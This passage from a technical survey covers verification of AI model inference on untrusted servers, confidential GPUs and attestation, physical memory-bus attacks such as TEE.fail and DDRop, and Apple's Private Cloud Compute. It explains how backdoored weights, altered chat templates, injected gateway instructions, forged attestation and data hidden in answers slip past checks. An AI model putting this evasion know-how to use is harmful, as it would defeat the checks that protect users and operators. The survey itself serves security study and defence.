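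*DiFR* (2025) addresses this weakness by checking which tokens the machine picked. The software uses a random number to pick each token. If the machine and the checker generate these numbers from the same starting value, or seed, they should almost always pick the same tokens. An invented answer would contain many tokens that the checker would not have picked.

This check needs no data beyond the answer and the seed. With 300 tokens, it separated a model compressed to 4 bits from the correct one almost perfectly. *DiFR* also introduces an activation fingerprint that performs as well as earlier ones while sending 25% to 75% less data.

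A client can use the token check on services that sell access to open models, without any special arrangement. The client asks the service to always choose the most likely token, which removes the randomness, and then replays the answer on a trusted copy of the model. The client still has to run that copy or have someone else run it.

### A network whose members check one another

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeriLLM* that TOPLOC needs a trusted party to repeat the calculation. Their system has other machines in the network do this instead. As in Petals, each machine holds a few consecutive layers of the model, but here a group of several machines holds the same layers. For each request, a random draw selects one machine from each group to do the work and others to check it. Anyone can verify afterwards that the draw was fair.

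While the model writes its answer, a coordinating program called the scheduler saves the activations that pass from one group to the next. Each working machine signs a hash of its output, so it can't change the numbers later. After the answer is complete, each checker receives the saved input for its layers and recalculates the output in one pass. The checker for the last layers also tests whether the model would have chosen the tokens in the answer, which TOPLOC does not do.

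A checker could save work by approving everything. To prevent this, each checker must publish a hash of its own result before it sees the original. It then compares the two and records a verdict that others can't yet read. Another random draw then chooses the positions at which every checker must reveal its numbers. A program on a blockchain, a public shared record, compares these numbers and counts the votes. Machines put down a deposit when they join and lose money if their numbers or verdicts are wrong.

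A result passes the main comparison only if fewer than 5% of the exponents disagree and the average error is within 0.01 of zero. Two further rules limit differences in the fractions. With these thresholds, the system detected 99.85% of attacks and wrongly rejected 1.9% of correct results. The tests used one model with seven billion weights on ten machines of three types, so the rates could be quite different for other models and hardware.

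It is unclear how much computation checking takes. Wang and colleagues claim that it takes about 1% of the work of producing an answer, but in their timings, writing a 128-token answer took 1,278 milliseconds and the checking pass took 33, which is 2.6%. If three checkers each took that long, the total would be about 8%. This is still far less than producing the answer three times, which a client would have to do to hold a majority vote among separate chains.

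Checkers might also work together to approve false answers. If 30% of the machines in a large network are dishonest and each result gets three checkers, dishonest machines will make up most of the checkers 21.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues assume only that most machines in the whole network are honest. If dishonest checkers reject a correct answer, the machine that produced it can pay for a second check by a larger group and gets the money back if it wins. According to their formula, with 70% of machines honest, a group of 58 would give the right verdict at least 99% of the time.

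This appeal is less useful if the checkers approve a false answer, because the machine that produced it has no reason to object. One of the checkers has to object instead, so the system needs at least one honest checker for each task, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If 30% of machines were dishonest and each task had three checkers, all three would be dishonest in 2.7% of cases. Malware that spread through the network's own software could make this much more common by infecting the checkers too.

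Checking also exposes the prompt to more machines. The checkers for the first layers receive the whole prompt and answer as tokens. Those for later layers receive activations, from which an attacker can usually recover the text. A network with three checkers in each group would expose every conversation to four times as many machines.

### Auditing a model whose weights are secret

A client can't recalculate anything for a proprietary model, because the company doesn't release the weights. Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE for this case. The provider keeps evidence that the client can check later through a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor meant to keep data and programs safe even from the machine's owner.

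The provider first publishes a hash of the model's weights. It then runs requests on ordinary GPUs, saves the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and sends their hashes to the client. The client can pick a block to check at any later time. The protected environment loads that block's weights and saved activations and checks that they match the hashes. It then recalculates the block's output and reports to the client whether it matches the saved version.

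The hashes prevent the provider from changing its records after the client picks a block. They don't have to match the recalculated numbers, so small rounding differences won't make a correct machine fail the check. Each block's output is also the next block's input, which links the blocks from the client's prompt to the answer.

On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, the recording slowed inference by 4% to 15% and required about 1 to 4 megabytes of storage per request. Checking one block took 6 to 27 seconds because the protected environment used an ordinary processor, while the original requests took about a third of a second. The method saves money only if the client checks a small share of the work.

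Jin and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could keep tampering within the allowed error, which Ong and colleagues' experiments did not cover. They searched for the smallest changes to the activations that would alter the model's prediction. In bfloat16, many of these changes were no larger than the normal differences between machines, so no threshold could separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, the normal differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, so the changes could be detected.

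Finding such a change takes time, and the provider has to answer within seconds. But Jin and colleagues don't consider this time limit a guarantee, and they recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic for inference. The weights would then need twice as much memory as at 16 bits, which many providers would be reluctant to pay for.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted checker or protected hardware. The operator would send a proof that the answer came from the committed weights, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. Rounding would not cause disagreements, because these systems first translate the model into exact arithmetic. According to Ong and colleagues, this translation makes the model's answers worse and prevents it from running on fast serving software.

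The main obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. By 2024, zkLLM could handle a language model with 13 billion weights, but it needed about 15 minutes for each token. Ong and colleagues calculate that proving a 2,000-token answer at this speed would take about 23 days.

Later systems are faster, but Jin and colleagues still estimate that a proof takes thousands of times as much computation as running the model normally. This is too slow for conversation, although a proof could be worthwhile in a rare dispute over a single token. Wang and colleagues allow for this in their network, where one honest checker could use a proof to overrule the others.

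### Ten altered answers

Checking every answer may be impractical, so a client can recheck a random share. The chance of catching an attacker depends on how many answers the attacker alters.

Suppose a node gives 100,000 answers in a month and a backdoor alters ten of them. If the client rechecks a share $r$ of all answers, and a recheck always recognises an altered one, the chance of catching at least one is

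$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^{10}$$

If the client rechecks 1% of the answers, the chance is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. To reach 95%, the client has to recheck $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or about 26%, of them.

| Altered answers | Chance of catching one with 1% rechecked | Share to recheck for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.3% |

An operator who always substitutes a cheaper model, as some resellers appear to do, is much easier to catch. Every answer comes from the wrong model, so a client who rechecks a random 1% of answers has a 95% chance of catching one within the first 300 answers. Random checks therefore work well against operators who cheat to save money, but poorly against intruders who want to change a few particular answers.

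If the machine alters ten answers, the client has to recheck about 26% of all the answers, whatever the total. That means rechecking about 26,000 answers out of 100,000, or about 260,000 out of a million.

False alarms may be a bigger problem than the cost. If a check wrongly rejects 1.9% of correct answers, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, rechecking 26,000 answers will produce about 490 false alarms. The sample will probably contain only two or three of the altered answers. The client would need a more exact second check, for example one run on the same type of GPU as the original, to tell them from the false alarms.

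An attacker who stays on the machine is easier to catch. If the backdoor alters ten answers every month and the client rechecks 1% of all answers, the client has about a 70% chance of catching at least one altered answer over a year.

The client can improve these odds by choosing which answers to recheck. Jin and colleagues suggest concentrating on the parts of the work that a likely attack would have to change. A client worried about altered commands could recheck every tool call and only a small share of ordinary text. The client should also choose answers only after the machine has committed to them and keep the choice secret. Otherwise, malware could alter only the answers that won't be checked.

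Random checks can also deter a provider that fears exposure, but an intruder on someone else's machine risks only losing access to it.

### What a perfect check would miss

Even a check that made no mistakes would show only that the agreed model produced a certain answer from a certain prompt.

Checking answers would not detect spyware copying data, because copying doesn't change the answers. Some checks also create more data to steal. For example, AFTUNE's saved activations stay in the provider's storage until the client decides whether to audit them, and an intruder who copied them could recover much of the conversation.

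Rerunning the model to check its answers would not detect a poisoned file that the operator and the checker both use. If both downloaded a model with a backdoor in its weights, both would produce the attacker's answer, and the results would match. The same would happen if both used an altered chat template. A checker who used a clean template would notice the difference, as long as the recheck included an answer that the trigger had affected.

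The checker would also miss changes made outside the step it checks. A gateway can add instructions before the prompt reaches the node or alter the answer after it leaves. If the checker gets both texts from the node, it will confirm that the model answered the altered prompt correctly and never see the answer the client received. The client can make these changes detectable by giving the checker the prompt it sent and the answer it got, but the checker can then read the whole conversation.

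A check can also come too late. AFTUNE takes several seconds to check one block, and a client may start an audit days after the answer arrives. A coding agent usually runs a tool call as soon as the call arrives, so an audit could identify an altered command only after it had run.

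## Confidential GPUs and the TEE.fail attack

In attestation, the node's hardware sends signed evidence of the node's software, and the client sends its data only after accepting that evidence. Checking the node's answer can't keep the prompt private, because by then the node has already read it.

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, which on current servers is usually a whole virtual machine whose memory the rest of the computer can't read. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that the processor blocks access by other software, including the cloud provider's operating system, and that many designs also encrypt the memory. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects part of a program instead of a virtual machine.

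### What happens before the client sends its data

As the protected virtual machine starts, the hardware measures its software by calculating hashes. A common method adds one component at a time:

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1},\ c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the next component, such as the kernel, $m_{i-1}$ is the measurement so far, and $H$ is the hash function. Changing one byte of any component changes the final measurement. An intruder can't restore the original measurement by adding something later, because nobody knows how to find data that makes a modern hash produce a chosen value.

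The processor then puts the measurement in a report and signs it with a key derived from a secret in the hardware. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the key, so the client can trace the signature back to Intel or AMD. The virtual machine can add to the report a fingerprint of the key for its encrypted connection. This is meant to show the client that the connection ends inside the virtual machine, where the host can't read it.

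The client compares the measurement with the expected value for software it trusts. It can calculate this value from the software's files or get it from the publisher, ideally through a public log. It also checks that the processor has the necessary security updates. The client sends prompts, or the key that unlocks its data, only if both checks pass. The owner of a secret model can do the same checks before releasing the key to the weights.

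### Extending the protection to a GPU

A processor can't protect data that it hands to an ordinary GPU, so NVIDIA built a confidential mode into its H100 data-centre GPU. According to NVIDIA, the GPU measures its own software as it starts, opens a secure session with its driver inside the protected virtual machine, and produces a signed report. ksayid's *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing* describes how the user then compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values before sending any work to the GPU.

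A remote client usually can't make this comparison by hand, so software in the virtual machine does it. The client can trust the result because the processor's report shows which software made it. The client's trust in the GPU therefore depends on the processor's signature as well as NVIDIA's.

According to Edgeless Systems, a company that sells confidential-computing software, the GPU can't read the virtual machine's memory directly, so the virtual machine encrypts the data and places it in memory that both can reach. The GPU then copies and decrypts it. Malware on the host could read the shared memory but would find only encrypted data. Data inside the GPU is in plain text, but the H100 blocks direct access to its memory and turns off performance counters that could leak information.

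NVIDIA's release notes list a similar mode for the newer Blackwell B200, in which each protected virtual machine gets one GPU to itself. Larger models need several GPUs, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encryption on the links between them too.

### The cost in speed

Confidential GPUs add far less overhead than cryptographic proofs because the model runs at nearly its normal speed inside the GPU. Most of the extra work seems to be encrypting data transfers.

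*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) compared three models with confidential mode on and off. The relative slowdown was greatest for Llama-3.1-8B, about a third smaller for a model with 14 billion weights, and close to zero for Llama-3.1-70B on an H100. A larger model spends more time calculating each token, but the data it exchanges with the processor grows much less. If encryption added one millisecond per token, for example, a token that takes 20 milliseconds would take 5% longer, and one that takes 100 would take 1% longer.

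The H200, which has faster memory than the H100, slowed down more on the same models, probably because the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the total time on a faster GPU.

Confidential mode can still reduce a busy server's capacity when it runs a large model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured how many requests a server could handle at once. Confidential mode reduced output by a fairly steady amount, and the larger of the two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than it did normally. An operator may therefore need more GPUs to serve the same number of clients. On Blackwell GPUs, software and configuration changes made confidential inference almost as fast as ordinary inference.

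### What attestation reveals about an infected node

Attestation measures only the virtual machine, so the client gets the same valid report whether or not malware such as a miner is running on the host. That malware is less of a threat to the client because the host can't read the protected memory. An intruder with root access to the host could read every request on an ordinary node, but here would first have to break the hardware's protection.

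| Malicious code | Effect on the measurement | Consequence for the client |
|---|---|---|
| Miner or spyware on the host | None | The code can't read prompts unless the isolation fails |
| Rootkit in the virtual machine's boot image | Changes it | The check fails, and the client sends nothing |
| Program that enters the virtual machine after start-up | None | The code may read prompts and alter answers |
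| Backdoor in an approved model file | None | The client gets the attacker's answers |

SANSAR's extra loader and kernel module would have changed the measurement of a virtual machine that started from the altered boot image. An exposed Ray interface inside the virtual machine would still let a stranger submit a job, possibly several weeks after the measurement was taken. The measurement would also not cover the malicious LiteLLM package if the software downloaded it after start-up.

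Attestation is therefore better at catching malware that survives a restart than malware that exists only in memory. To survive a restart, malware has to change something the machine loads, which the hardware or start-up software may measure. Malware that arrives after start-up and disappears at shutdown avoids this check. Designers can reduce this weakness by preventing the machine from running anything outside the measured software, as Apple does on its own AI servers.

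The check also can't show that approved software is safe. A gateway running LiteLLM 1.82.6 would match its expected measurement and still contain the flaw that attackers later used to start their own programs. If the measurement leaves out the model file, the operator could replace the model without changing the report.

The isolation between host and virtual machine can fail too. AMD's *TDXRay* summarises research in which host software traced which parts of memory a protected Intel virtual machine used. Such patterns can leak information even if the contents stay encrypted. AMD considers these techniques outside the protection it promises for its own processors.

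A more serious software attack, called Fabricked, gave a malicious host full access to protected memory on AMD servers. It also let a malicious virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The attack always worked, and it required control of the server's start-up firmware but no physical access. Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed it in April 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

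An intruder who got into a server's management chip might be able to install the firmware that Fabricked required. AMD accepted the flaw as a vulnerability and released firmware updates. Sakurai notes that the attestation key changes with each update, so a client can refuse reports signed with an older key.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat attestation without exploiting a software flaw. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) controlled the server's operating system and recorded encrypted data as it passed through an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

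An earlier study estimated the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, mostly on second-hand parts, and needed only tweezers and simple soldering irons to build the interposer. They argue that a hobbyist could do the same.

The attack exploits a weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted result is identical. Someone who watches the memory can therefore recognise repeated values without the encryption key, and can sometimes work out secrets from the pattern.

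The researchers used fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors, both with DDR5, the current type of server memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the affected Intel products. On the AMD server, the researchers recovered a signing key from a program in a protected virtual machine. On the Intel server, they recovered the key that certifies the server's own attestation keys. Intel rated that server fully up to date, so installing every update would not have helped.

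With that key, an attacker can use any computer to sign a false report that a protected virtual machine was running approved software, although the software might be running without protection. Intel's certificate for the key would still be valid, because the key came from a real Intel processor.

The false report also undermines the GPU's attestation. The client relies on software in the virtual machine to make sure that the GPU's report belongs to the GPU doing the work. An attacker who can forge the virtual machine's report can leave that software out. Without breaking the GPU, Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They did this with two applications built on dstack, a Phala Network tool for running programs in protected virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed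 NVIDIA's attestation while running without protection.

A client of such a service would see every check succeed. The operator could read the prompts, change the answers or use a cheaper model. Malware on the operator's computer could do the same, although nobody has reported an intruder using a stolen attestation key in this way.

Protecting the attestation key better wouldn't be enough. In another test, Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines share a master key. They recovered one machine's private key from its protected memory and used it to get the master key, without needing the attestation key. The owner of an inference server could presumably use the same method to look for the keys that protect clients' connections.

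### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

Two earlier attacks in 2025, which Keysight (2025) compares, worked on DDR4, the previous type of memory. WireTap, by some of the TEE.fail researchers, cost about $1,000 and recovered the signing key from an Intel SGX server. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, cost less than $50. Its interposer could change which memory the processor reached, so the attacker could alter protected data as well as read it.

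In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Battering RAM, showed in *DDRop* that DDR5 servers were vulnerable to active attacks too. They built an interposer from $159 worth of parts. It drops some memory writes, so the processor keeps using old data that still decrypts correctly.

DDRop is more practical than TEE.fail because it needs only one brief visit to the machine. The earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which an operator might have noticed. The new interposer runs at full speed, and the rest of the attack runs in software. On Intel's TDX, a virtual machine containing a backdoor could pass attestation with the measurement of a trusted one, even in Intel's stricter memory-protection mode. In the default mode only, the researchers could also switch another customer's virtual machine into a debugging mode and copy its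 memory.

### The dispute over physical access

The manufacturers do not consider any of these physical attacks a failure of their products. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to its 2021 description of the encryption, which offers limited secrecy and no protection against altered or outdated data if the attacker has physical access. It did not plan to give the attacks a CVE number, the usual identifier for a security flaw, and it took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD also ruled out a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies repeated that position for DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

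De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to its own servers. Chuang and colleagues found many applications that used the technology specifically to avoid trusting the operator. In August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* still listed people with physical access among those the technology keeps out.

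Intel and AMD are right that their technical documents stated this limit before the attacks. But a client who receives a valid attestation report has little reason to read those documents, and the report doesn't show where the server is. The problem also has no CVE number, so it won't appear on the usual vulnerability lists. Intel reasonably advises clients to find out how the platforms they trust are physically protected, but this is difficult if the operator is anonymous.

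### Why a stranger's machine is the harder case

Physical attacks matter much less at a large cloud company, which keeps its servers in guarded buildings. An outsider who infects a server over the internet can't install an interposer, but an insider could. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers see dishonest cloud employees, technicians, law enforcement and anyone who can tamper with memory modules before delivery as possible attackers. KU Leuven (2025) warns that such an attack would leave no trace.

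In a network of independently owned servers, the client has most reason to suspect a server's owner, who may keep the machine at home. The owner controls the operating system and can open the case without anyone noticing. Chuang and colleagues found that many such networks accepted any machine with a valid attestation report, wherever it was. Attestation was supposed to mean that clients didn't have to trust the owner, but these attacks require the access that an owner already has.

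A client also can't limit the risk by choosing one honest owner, because a key stolen from one processor can sign reports on any computer. If 200 people own suitable processors and each independently has a 1% chance of stealing the key from their own, the chance that at least one key is stolen is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 86.6%. A client that accepts any valid report could then trust a forged one even if almost every owner is honest.

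### Proving where a machine is

Because the attacks require physical access, the main response has been to check where the processor is. Chuang and colleagues report that services using trusted execution environments seem to have moved toward verifying the processor's location or cloud provider. Some are also introducing allowlists of individual processors in secure buildings. Flashbots, the research organisation behind the blockchain service BuilderNet, replied that the TEE.fail researchers had attacked a laboratory copy of its system. Operators are not allowed to run the live service outside approved cloud environments.

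Developers have discussed having dstack, which the researchers used in their language-model test, combine a processor allowlist with evidence from a separate security chip in the server. Flashbots has designed a similar system that combines the processor's attestation with evidence from the data centre's operator. Intel has added its own form of ownership certificate. AMD already offered cloud companies a signing key that ties an attestation report to the company.

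Sakurai, who works at the confidential-computing company Acompany, proposes a simpler version. Each processor has a unique number, which the manufacturer's certificates tie to its reports. An organisation signs a list of the numbers of the processors it owns, and the client checks that the number in the attestation report is on the list. A forged report would still carry the number of the processor whose key the attacker stole, so it would fail the check unless that processor was on the list.

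In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Systems that use a separate security chip can take 300 to 550 milliseconds, but the difference matters little to a client that checks once per connection. The greater advantage of doing without the chip is having one fewer component to trust.

Organisations sign their own lists, so a dishonest inference company could sign the number of a server in somebody's garage and the cryptography would still work correctly. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group that keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, requires stronger evidence. According to Sakurai, this can include a visit by a member and a tamper-evident radio tag, and additions need a majority vote. This is slower and more expensive than self-signing, but it gives a client some reason to believe an unfamiliar company's claim about where its servers are.

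Location checks also help because attestation identifies the software on a machine but not which machine it is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research showing that an attacker can divert a connection from the intended server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The affected services included Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Sakurai argues that diversion is dangerous mainly if the other server is physically exposed, so a processor list would prevent the serious cases.

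With any of these methods, the client again has to trust the organisation responsible for the building. This requires less trust than relying on all the software on its servers, but it excludes most owners who run machines at home, unless the network limits them to work that isn't private.

### Repairs by late 2026

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Main result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical access, about $1,000 | Stolen Intel signing key | None planned |
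| Battering RAM | Physical access, under $50 | Protected memory read and changed | Stricter mode on newer Intel processors gives some protection |
| TEE.fail | Physical access, under $1,000 | Stolen Intel key and false GPU attestation | None planned |
| Fabricked | Control of start-up firmware | Protected AMD memory read and changed, false attestation | AMD firmware updates |
| DDRop | One brief visit, $159 in parts | False Intel attestation | None in software |

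Operators can fix Fabricked on existing servers by installing an update. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption on its current processors, because the encryption is part of the hardware. Sakurai does not think a robust hardware fix is realistic in 2026.

Intel's earlier SGX processors for personal computers encrypted the same data differently on every write, so they resisted this kind of attack. But that design could protect at most 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel discontinued it partly because it was slow. The server version uses weaker encryption so that it can protect as much as a terabyte. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it would not fit in the memory that the old design could protect.

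## Apple Private Cloud Compute: servers built to keep nothing

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to process itself. Apple designed the service's processor, server and operating system together, and left out most of the features that malware uses to stay on a machine. Most operators of confidential GPUs add a protected virtual machine to an ordinary server.

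The model has to read the request, so Apple can't encrypt it for the user alone, as it does with private messages. *Private Cloud Compute*, the design document Apple published in June 2024, sets five requirements for the servers. A server must use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards. Technical barriers must enforce this, so that users don't depend on company policy. Apple's administrators must have no privileged access, attackers must not be able to single out one user, and outside researchers must be able to verify all of these claims.

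### What can run and what can stay

The attackers behind Pickai and SANSAR got servers to run programs that the owners had not chosen. An Apple node runs only code from a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips, loads the list, and nobody can add to the list while the node is running. Programs on the node also can't write new code into memory and run it.

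A start-up service like Pickai's would never run, because it would not be on the list. An altered boot image like SANSAR's should fail the signature check when the machine starts. Apple protects the model files the same way, so an intruder couldn't replace the weights on the disk.

The nodes also have no remote command line, so a login key like the ones left by the attackers behind ShadowRay 2.0 and SANSAR would be useless. Even Apple's own engineers can't get one during an outage. Apple gives two reasons: an administrator repairing an ordinary server can copy user data by mistake, and criminals often steal administrators' credentials.

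Unlike an ordinary gateway, Apple's nodes have no general logging system. The only log entries and measurements that can leave the machine are of types Apple defined in advance. This prevents engineers from accidentally recording prompts while debugging, and it gives an implant one less way to send data out.

Anything an implant wrote to a node's data storage would become unreadable at the next restart, because the Secure Enclave encrypts this storage with random keys that it replaces each time it starts and never saves. The effect on stored data is similar to a manual wipe after an infection. The software also deletes each request after answering it, and periodically replaces the areas of memory that handle user data in case an error has left something there.

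An implant held only in memory could still last until the node restarts. IronCore Labs, a security company that reviewed the design in 2024, pointed out that it was not known how often the nodes restart.

### Hiding who sent a request

The user's device checks the certificate and attestation of particular nodes, then encrypts each request directly to those nodes' keys. Apple's load balancers, which distribute requests among the nodes, therefore can't read what they forward, whereas a gateway can. Each node's Secure Enclave holds its secret key, and Apple designed it so that nobody can copy the key out.

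Only a small group of nodes can decrypt each request, so an attacker who controls one node can read only a small share of all requests. The attacker could still spy on one person if they could steer that person's requests to the compromised node. Apple tries to prevent this by hiding who sent each request, a method it calls target diffusion.

The device sends the request through another company's relay, which can see the device's internet address but can't read the request. Apple's load balancer receives the request from the relay, so it doesn't receive the device's address.

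Apple also has to confirm that a device is entitled to use the service without learning which device it is. It uses blind signatures, which let it sign a token without seeing it. In the simplest form, the device multiplies the token $t$ by $r^e$, where $r$ is a random number and $e$ is part of Apple's public key. Apple signs the result by raising it to its secret power $d$:

$$(t\,r^{e})^{d} \equiv t^{d}\,r \pmod n$$

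Apple chooses its keys so that raising $r$ to the power $e$ and then to the power $d$ gives $r$ again. The device removes $r$ and is left with $t^d$, which is Apple's signature on a token Apple has never seen. When the device later uses the token, Apple can confirm the signature but can't connect it to the earlier exchange.

Suppose an attacker has compromised one node in a fleet of 10,000 and wants to read the prompts of a journalist who sends 20 requests a day, or 7,300 a year. If the load balancer spreads requests evenly, the chance that the compromised node handles at least one of them in a year is $1 - 0.9999^{7300}$, or about 52%. The attacker would probably see no more than one or two, mixed with strangers' requests, and could recognise them only if the text identified the journalist. An attacker who could steer the journalist's requests to that node might see all 7,300.

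Apple says an attacker would need to control both the relay and the load balancer to steer a user's requests to a compromised node, and that outsiders can check statistically whether the load balancer chooses nodes fairly. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* names the relay companies as Fastly and Cloudflare and points out that, if they colluded with Apple, they could identify a user and send that user's requests to such a node. Target diffusion therefore protects better against outside attackers than against Apple.

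### The public record of approved software

Attestation gives a device a measurement of the node's software, but the user can't tell from it whether the software is safe. Apple therefore publishes measurements of its software releases in a transparency log, a public record from which it can't remove entries without detection. A device sends data only to nodes whose measurements match an entry in the log.

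Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, modelled the log as a Merkle tree, a common structure for such records. The tree combines the entries in pairs until a single hash covers all of them. With four entries, the final hash is

$$R = H\big(H(m_1, m_2),\ H(m_3, m_4)\big)$$

where $m_1$ to $m_4$ are the measurements and $H$ is the hash function. To prove that $m_3$ is in the log, Apple's server supplies $m_4$ and $H(m_1, m_2)$, and the device recalculates $R$. The proof stays short as the log grows, and a log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes. If anyone changed or deleted an old entry, the log would no longer be consistent with the values of $R$ that other people had saved.

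A government could order Apple to build a version of the server software that copies one person's prompts. That person's device would refuse to use it unless Apple added it to the log, where researchers could see and examine it. Apple could try to show the target a false copy of the log with the extra entry, but the two copies would have different values of $R$, and anyone who compared them would notice. Husain and Nguyen's model does not cover a false copy of the log. The special version would also receive requests without names attached, so it would have to recognise its target from the text.

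The log can't guarantee that anyone examines a release before people use it. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of adding the entry, or sooner if the related updates are already available. A malicious release could therefore serve users for up to three months before researchers could read it. The entry would remain as permanent evidence, which is a strong deterrent for a company with a reputation to lose, but it wouldn't help people whose prompts had already leaked.

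### Where an implant would stop and where it could remain

| How the implant gets in | What happens |
|---|---|
| A stranger submits a program, as on an open Ray cluster | Blocked, because the node runs only code that Apple has signed |
| An intruder adds a start-up service or a rootkit | Blocked for the same reason |
| A node runs a release that is missing from the log | Shows at once, and devices send the node nothing |
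| A crafted request exploits a flaw in a listed release | Can remain until the restart, and can then return |
| A listed release contains a harmful function | Can remain until somebody finds it in the published software |
| Somebody alters the hardware before delivery | Shows if an inspection finds it, and otherwise can remain |

A flaw in approved software is probably the easiest way in for an outsider, who only has to send a request. Apple wrote the software that controls inference in Swift, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and that software handles the first stage of each request in a separate area of memory. An intruder who got past this still couldn't load a new program, but might make pieces of the approved code run in an order its authors never intended. Apple's processors resist this technique by checking that nobody has altered the addresses that tell a program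 where to go next.

If that defence failed too, the implant could read requests as they passed through, but it would still need a way to get them out. The logs are restricted. However, a node always has to return answers, and in principle the intruder could hide other people's text in the answer to their own request. The backdoor that Küchler and colleagues built into a model's graph got data out in a similar way.

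A restart would remove this implant, but every node running the same release would have the same flaw. Until Apple fixed the software, the intruder could send the crafted request again while attestation showed nothing wrong.

Harmful code could also be part of the release itself, and Husain and Nguyen tested whether the client would detect it. They were studying Apple Reference Image, a feature that sends raw photographs to Private Cloud Compute and returns a signed version to prove that a real camera took the picture. They built a small imitation of the service on their own computer, with two versions of the server software. Both processed the photographs identically, but one also calculated and kept a gradient, the set of adjustments that would train a model on the photograph.

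A gradient may sound harmless, but it can contain the original picture. If a model's first layer multiplies each input value $x_j$ by a weight $W_{ij}$ and adds a constant $b_i$, the gradients of the model's error $L$ give the input back by simple division:

$$x_j = \frac{\partial L / \partial W_{ij}}{\partial L / \partial b_i}$$

The researchers put the measurements of both versions in their log and tested them on 27 photographs. Both versions passed every check and returned identical files. The researchers rebuilt the 64-by-64-pixel input from about 48 kilobytes of saved gradient, with errors too small to see.

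Husain and Nguyen's experiment shows that a device's check can't distinguish a release that protects users' privacy from one that doesn't if both are on the list. They don't claim that Apple trains on users' photographs, and their imitation lacked Apple's restrictions on storage and logs. On a real node, a release that kept gradients would also need permission to store or send them, and that permission would have to appear in the published software. Husain and Nguyen recommend that independent experts verify what each release is allowed to keep and send.

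Hardware is harder for outsiders to inspect. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacture, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams compare records from independent sources while an outside observer watches. The node gets its certificate only after this check, and devices won't send data to a node without one.

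Apple accepts that a skilled attacker with physical access might still extract data from a node, whereas Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from the protection they promise. Apple's protection for this case is target diffusion, which means an attacker who altered a node could not predict which users' requests it would receive.

### What outside researchers have found

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, published in October 2024, introduced a research environment that runs the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Researchers can use it to inspect releases, check the log and modify the software to see how it behaves. Apple also published the source code of several important components, including the one that filters logs.

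Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that lets the attacker run any code with any permissions. The other maximum rewards are $250,000 for getting a user's request data out of the protected system, $150,000 for doing so from a privileged network position, $100,000 for running code that attestation doesn't cover, and $50,000 for finding an accidental leak caused by a configuration mistake.

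In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), the most detailed outside study, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Macs and iPhones and found that it follows the published protocol. The software also chooses automatically when to use the cloud. The user gets no notice and can't limit the device to local models. Even summarising an email sends the email to a node.

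The researchers found several faults in the tokens. A device uses a long-lived token to get batches of one-time tokens, and it sends both kinds with a request. Each one-time token carries an extra number that links it to the long-lived one, so anyone with all three can tell which requests came from the same device. Apple provides all three only to the node that answers the request. An outsider therefore couldn't link requests this way, but an implant on a node could group that node's requests by device.

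Dittmar and colleagues also used the same one-time token for two to five requests. They mixed tokens from two Macs, and the service accepted them, although Apple's documentation described a check that the tokens belong together. The nodes also skipped the signature check on the long-lived token, even though the published source code included it.

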